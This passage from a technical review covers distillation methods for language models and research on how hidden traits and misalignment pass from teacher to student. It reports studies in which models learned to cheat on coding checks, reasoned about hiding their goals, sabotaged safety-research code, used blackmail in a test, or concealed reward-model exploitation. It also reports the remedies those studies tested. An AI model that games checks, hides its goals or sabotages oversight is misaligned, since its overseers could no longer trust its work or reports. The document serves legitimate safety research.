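At 90% acceptance, a chunk of 5 tokens yields 4.7 committed tokens on average, and no chunk length can raise that average above 10. PTA's figures are consistent with this limit. In the image setting, the teacher replaced 11.6% of the committed tokens and nearly every chunk contained a replacement, which implies about eight accepted tokens per chunk. If the student usually completes its 128-token proposals, it discards more than nine-tenths of what it writes. A much shorter chunk would probably use less compute, but Park and colleagues didn't vary the length.

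Xu and colleagues estimate that generating text with SKD, which proposes five tokens at a time, takes 1.72 times as much computation as letting the student write alone. Having the teacher write everything would take about 3.5 times as much. The software setup can affect speed more than these differences in computation. Wu and colleagues first ran the two models on separate servers, so each check had to process the whole text again. Putting both models in one program made generation 21 to 71 times faster.

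PTA recovers some time by filling idle slots with rollouts for later updates. The system pauses an unfinished rollout only after an accepted chunk or a completed tool call, then resumes it with the updated student, hence "persistent" in the name. The old text may be stale for the new student, but the same frozen teacher checks everything added to it. On average, 20 extra rollouts finished alongside each batch of 32. That is 63% more rollouts per step, but each step took about a third longer, so throughput rose by only 24%. Park and colleagues compare this only with PTA without the extra rollouts, so their comparison doesn't show whether PTA trains faster or slower than ordinary distillation.

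Checking less often is another way to save time. In a simulated household, *UOPD* (2026) replaced a single student action at a turn where the teacher's confidence was low. This raised task success more than replacing an action at a random turn. In Liu and colleagues' method, the teacher scores each turn the student proposes and replaces it with probability $s/(1+s)$, where $s$ measures how much the teacher disagrees with the student. A score of 0.25 gives a 20% chance of replacement, and a score of 3 gives 75%. They report that training takes only modestly longer than on-policy distillation.

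### When the teacher is removed

Once trained, a student has to work without these corrections. In some methods, the teacher gradually intervenes less as the student improves. In SKD's translation runs, the teacher's share of the tokens fell from 41% to about 5%, and in Wang and colleagues' own method it fell from 16% to 5%. Liu and colleagues' teacher also took over less and less, and they tested their students without it. On ScienceWorld, the 1.7B student scored 27.5%, compared with 17.1% after ordinary on-policy distillation.

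PTA's image student became independent of the teacher more slowly. The teacher rejected 12.7% of its tokens at the start and still rejected 9.8% after 150 updates. Nearly all the chunks still contained a correction at that point, so the student had hardly ever had to continue from a long stretch of its own text.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that a student trained with PTA hasn't seen the errors its rejected calls would have caused. They rely on the reinforcement learning that follows to provide that experience, since the student then writes and acts without the teacher. The final scores suggest that this sequence works on their tasks, but don't measure how well the student recovers after a bad call. Without the reinforcement learning stage, there would be less reason to expect the student to be able to recover.

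## Two experiments on what the checks do not catch

The methods described so far train the policy on outputs that a teacher or a verifier has judged good. These checks cover only whether the proof holds, the tests pass, or a stronger model would have chosen the same token, and the policy may also learn things they don't cover. Two experiments from 2025 looked for such side effects. In one, a teacher passed on a preference through lists of numbers that had nothing to do with it. In the other, a model that learned to cheat on coding checks also behaved worse on unrelated tasks.

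### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from text that seems to contain no trace of them, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats, and ask the copy for its favourite animal.

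In Cloud and colleagues' best-known case, GPT-4.1 nano chose the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher instructed to love owls, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time. Training on numbers from a teacher without that instruction had no comparable effect.

Misalignment, meaning a tendency towards harmful or deceptive behaviour, can pass to a student in the same way. In one version of the experiment, which closely resembled the imitation stage of DeepSeek-R1, a misaligned teacher wrote reasoning for school mathematics problems. A filter kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless, but the student still became more misaligned. According to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, traits passed even through examples that the researchers had read and judged neutral.

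Reading the examples may not reveal the teacher's bias, because no single example has to look unusual. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw that matched only how often the biased teacher used each number. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models. They produced only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so most of the signal in those models must come from the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

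### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that explains why imitation on unrelated text can transfer a trait. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait by moving its weights a small distance $\delta$. On any input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\delta$, where $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student imitates the teacher on that input by reducing the squared difference between their outputs, its first step is

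$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The last quantity measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction, and it can't be negative, whatever the input is about.

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its output on number prompts is $a+0.5b$, and its preference for owls is $b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $b$ by 0.1, which also raises its output on number prompts by 0.05. If a student starts from the same weights, closing this gap in output by gradient descent raises its $a$ by 0.04 and its $b$ by 0.02. The student gains a fifth of the teacher's added preference for owls from numbers alone. If another student's output on number prompts were $a-0.5b$, closing the same gap would lower its $b$ by 0.02.

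The proof covers a single small step and doesn't establish how large the effect will be, or whether it occurs between models with different starting weights. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, transfer between such models failed. The only two different models between which it worked were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share their starting weights.

Later work has found transfer between teachers and students that don't share an initialization, though usually much less of it. Tang and colleagues trained many 160-million-parameter Pythia students on filtered numbers and counted a transfer when a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

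| How the student's base model differs from the teacher's | Students above every control (%) | Median increase among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 97 | 35.3 |
| Order of the pre-training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both | 19 | 0.8 |

The strongest transfers between different models often required training the student for so long that it became worse at modeling ordinary text. In the OLMo family, sharing pre-training data helped transfer more than sharing starting weights, so shared starting weights aren't the only similarity that matters. Traits may transfer between models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transferring a favourable view of New York City or Ronald Reagan between model families through normal-looking text, but prose can also contain faint hints that a filter misses.

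Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust even between identical models. They used LoRA, a common method that saves memory by training a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. Transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

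Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect while training all the weights of a Pythia model, so the effect doesn't require LoRA. The sensitivity to prompts matters more for developers, because a student model could pass a test under one system prompt and show the trait under another.

### When the student writes the text

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text instead of the teacher's, but the proof above applies to any input. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with misaligned teachers. They made each teacher by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The student started from the same aligned model and trained on either 1,200 harmless prompts across many everyday topics or 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows how often the students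 gave coherent but misaligned answers after training. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

| Training | Everyday prompts (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the teacher's responses | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Match the teacher's full distribution on its responses | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy distillation with sampled tokens | 67.2 | 24.5 |

Askin and colleagues found that, on everyday prompts, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than imitation did, even though they had filtered the teacher's responses. They also filtered the student's rollouts before each update, which removed 15% to 20% of them but did not change the result. The filter discards harmful text, but the teacher's scores on the harmless text that remains still pull the student towards the teacher.

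The everyday prompts are a weaker case of subliminal learning than the numbers, because they ask for the kinds of response, such as advice, that the teachers had learned to get wrong. The mathematics problems are a stricter test. They passed on much less, but still more than tripled the original rate.

The effect also works in reverse. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, all three kinds of training brought the students' behaviour close to the original model's.

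Tang and colleagues found on-policy transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, with no consistent advantage for identical ones. This may not count against the importance of a shared start, because their loss compared probabilities across the whole vocabulary. A teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, and the student can learn that directly even if the word never appears in the text. When the researchers used a loss over the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from it, transfer fell sharply. Almost none remained from a Pythia teacher with 160 million weights to a student with 410 million, while some remained between identical models.

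A trait can therefore reach the student by an open route, through the probabilities of related words, or by a hidden one, through changes in unrelated predictions. Full-vocabulary distillation like DeepSeek-V4's leaves the open route available to any teacher. The hidden route should work best for same-origin teachers, which kept distillation stable in the MiMo experiments.

Developers can try to block a trait if they know to look for it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect as the student learning a direction in its internal activations that produces the trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proposes limiting movement along such a direction during training. Neither approach helps much with a trait that nobody suspects.

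### Replacing examples instead of deleting them

Filtering can also fail with traits that developers didn't instill on purpose. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* studied two habits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year is 2026 and using blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained model on 10,000 prompts and varied only which model wrote the answers. Both habits appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared when they came from other developers' models.

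They then looked at the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with another model's removed the doubts about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Deletion leaves the student with no examples of those situations, so the student may extend the behaviour from neighbouring examples, while a replacement demonstrates a different behaviour.

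The two Gemini models have different starting weights, so Google DeepMind counts this as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause. Whatever the cause, a second teacher may be more useful than a stricter filter.

### Traits in a judge's scores

A verifier gives the student only a score, which can carry much less information about a hidden trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a judge's trait can still pass to the student. Their students wrote lists of numbers or invented words and were trained on them with GRPO. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, prompted or fine-tuned to favor one animal, and the reward was the probability it assigned to the list. They paired each run with another whose judge favored a different animal, so that they could subtract the changes that any judge would have caused.

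In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference moved significantly towards its judge's animal. Removing only the difference between the two judges' rewards eliminated the transfer. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several of these settings the students' actual answers barely changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from another model family. This is another argument for using a separate judge instead of having a model grade itself, which DeepSeek-V4's specialists do on tasks such as writing.

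Selection can even create a preference without a biased model. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers and changed the models' favourite animal by choosing which numbers to leave out of the loss. They picked those numbers to have this effect, so an ordinary answer check is unlikely to do the same by accident. But the experiment shows that a model can learn something from filtering that isn't in any of the accepted examples.

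### What a model learns from cheating

A verifier can cause a more direct problem when it accepts bad work. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pre-trained model general knowledge of how to cheat on coding checks, through either synthetic documents or hints in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks with vulnerable checks.

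The model's scores on misalignment tests rose at about the time it learned to cheat, although nothing in training had rewarded the behaviour those tests measured. In about half of its responses to a simple question about its goals, the model reasoned about hiding them. In a simulated safety-research project, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage the code it was writing. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow bad habit to broadly bad behaviour.

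Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the later safety training more varied, and changing the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable. The first also served as a control, showing that training on these tasks didn't by itself cause the misalignment.

Discarding the cheating rollouts afterwards worked less well. Askin and colleagues cite the study as a case where this filtering did not remove the misalignment, and they group it with subliminal learning. The comparison makes sense because the remaining rollouts came from a model that had already learned to cheat, just as the filtered numbers came from a teacher with a preference for owls.

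The researchers made cheating more likely than in ordinary training by choosing vulnerable tasks and telling the model about the weaknesses. Outside researchers can't inspect the tasks or the model. The study therefore shows that cheating can lead to wider misalignment, but not how often it does.

### Replications with open models

Three groups repeated the experiment in 2026 and got different results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. Their baselines had the same training but no opportunities to cheat. Most models learned to cheat, but only some became more misaligned. In the version with synthetic documents alone, the highest average across six misalignment tests was 12.8%. One test, in which the model can frame a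 colleague for misconduct, contributed 10.8 of those points, so the average is a poor measure of how widely misalignment had spread.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B with hints in the prompt. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in the runs where they never learned to.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found no wider misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of vulnerable coding tasks, without documents or hints, and both models discovered ways to cheat. The cheating spread to some new tasks, but scores on Anthropic's misalignment tests stayed near zero. Both models did become misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code.

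Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about cheating may lead a model to treat cheating as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character, while a model that discovers many separate tricks may learn only the tricks. This fits their result and Anthropic's, but Golechha and colleagues also used documents and saw inconsistent effects. Jose and Stastny trained the same model on the same tasks with and without first giving it documents about cheating. Misalignment rose further with the documents, which gives the suggestion some support, but it also rose without them, so documents aren't necessary for the effect.

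The evidence that cheating leads to more cheating is more consistent. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models trained to exploit some kinds of flawed verifier also exploited other kinds more often, while Qwen models did so only when asked to. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model that had learned to cheat before reinforcement learning cheated more during it, and also cheated on unfamiliar tasks. A flawed check can therefore affect how a model behaves on tasks the check doesn't grade, even if wider misalignment turns out to be rare.

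### Better verifiers

Closing the gaps in a check removes the cause of the cheating, and good evidence supports this remedy. Jose and Stastny trained the same model on a repaired version of their tasks, and it ended up less misaligned than the models that had learned to cheat.

Large developers can't repair every task by hand. Cursor had to find its model's reward hacking through monitoring, after training had begun to reward it. Xiaomi tries to find weaknesses earlier. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes removing leaked solutions from coding environments, restricting network access, and then running a separate agent whose only task was to cheat. The developers fixed the weaknesses it found and reran it until it could no longer cheat in any environment. They also added alignment data before reinforcement learning and continued to audit rollouts during it.

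This procedure gives a clear stopping point, but that point depends on the agent that does the searching. The policy gets far more attempts during training and keeps improving, so it may find weaknesses the agent missed, and the later audits are still necessary.

### Prompts that change what a cheat teaches

Developers can also accept that some cheating will happen and try to limit what the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable for this task. The verifier, reward and advantage stay the same, but the update raises the probability of the rollout given its prompt, so the prompt affects which changes to the model would make the rollout more likely. If the prompt forbids cheating, a greater tendency to break rules would make a cheating rollout more likely, whereas a greater tendency to follow instructions is enough if the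 prompt allows it.

Anthropic found that this reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. In Jose and Stastny's replication, inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit, but there was little misalignment to prevent. In a discussion of the post, they agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made those runs hard to interpret. Yudelson and Ivanov did the opposite: they told the model that cheating was evil but still rewarded it for cheating. This should have increased misalignment if the explanation above were complete, but it had almost no effect.

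Inoculation can also hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they included that prompt in later tests on unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if another model had written the training text, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written it. Under two similar prompts, including one that asked for right answers, the model trained on its own text showed no misalignment. Reinforcement learning is closer to training on the model's own text, because the policy generates its own rollouts, but these experiments used only supervised fine-tuning.

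Mixing in good data has a similar weakness. When insecure code made up 20% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the model was asked to answer in a code template. Further training on harmless conversations worked better. After 10,000 examples, a model first trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the template, still about ten times its rate without it.

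### Auditing the finished model

An audit looks for bad behaviour directly, whatever caused it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its reward model and hide that it was doing so. Three teams found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Sheshadri and colleagues have released a similar model so that others can test auditing methods on it.

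The 2026 experiments show that questioning a model isn't enough to predict its behaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then defended this view, even when challenged, so an auditor who relied on its stated beliefs would have expected the documents to reduce misalignment. But after reinforcement learning, its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents.

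Auditors can improve their chances of finding misalignment by using what developers know about the training. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest including prompts that resemble the training data, since a format familiar from training can bring out misalignment that ordinary questions miss. Yudelson and Ivanov's models passed an automated audit of their general behaviour, and the change in behaviour appeared mainly on coding tasks and other tasks where the reward was easy to guess.

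Teachers need auditing too, before distillation begins. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces most of the model's safety-related behaviour to pre-training and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, though the researchers don't extend this to other model families. Testing a teacher's behaviour may underestimate what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers that liked bears about equally, but those that read the preference at the start of each training document passed on much less of it than those that read it at the end.

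None of these studies follows misalignment through a whole multi-teacher pipeline like DeepSeek's or Xiaomi's. To test this directly, researchers could let one specialist learn to cheat, distil it into a student on unrelated prompts, and run the same misalignment tests on both models.
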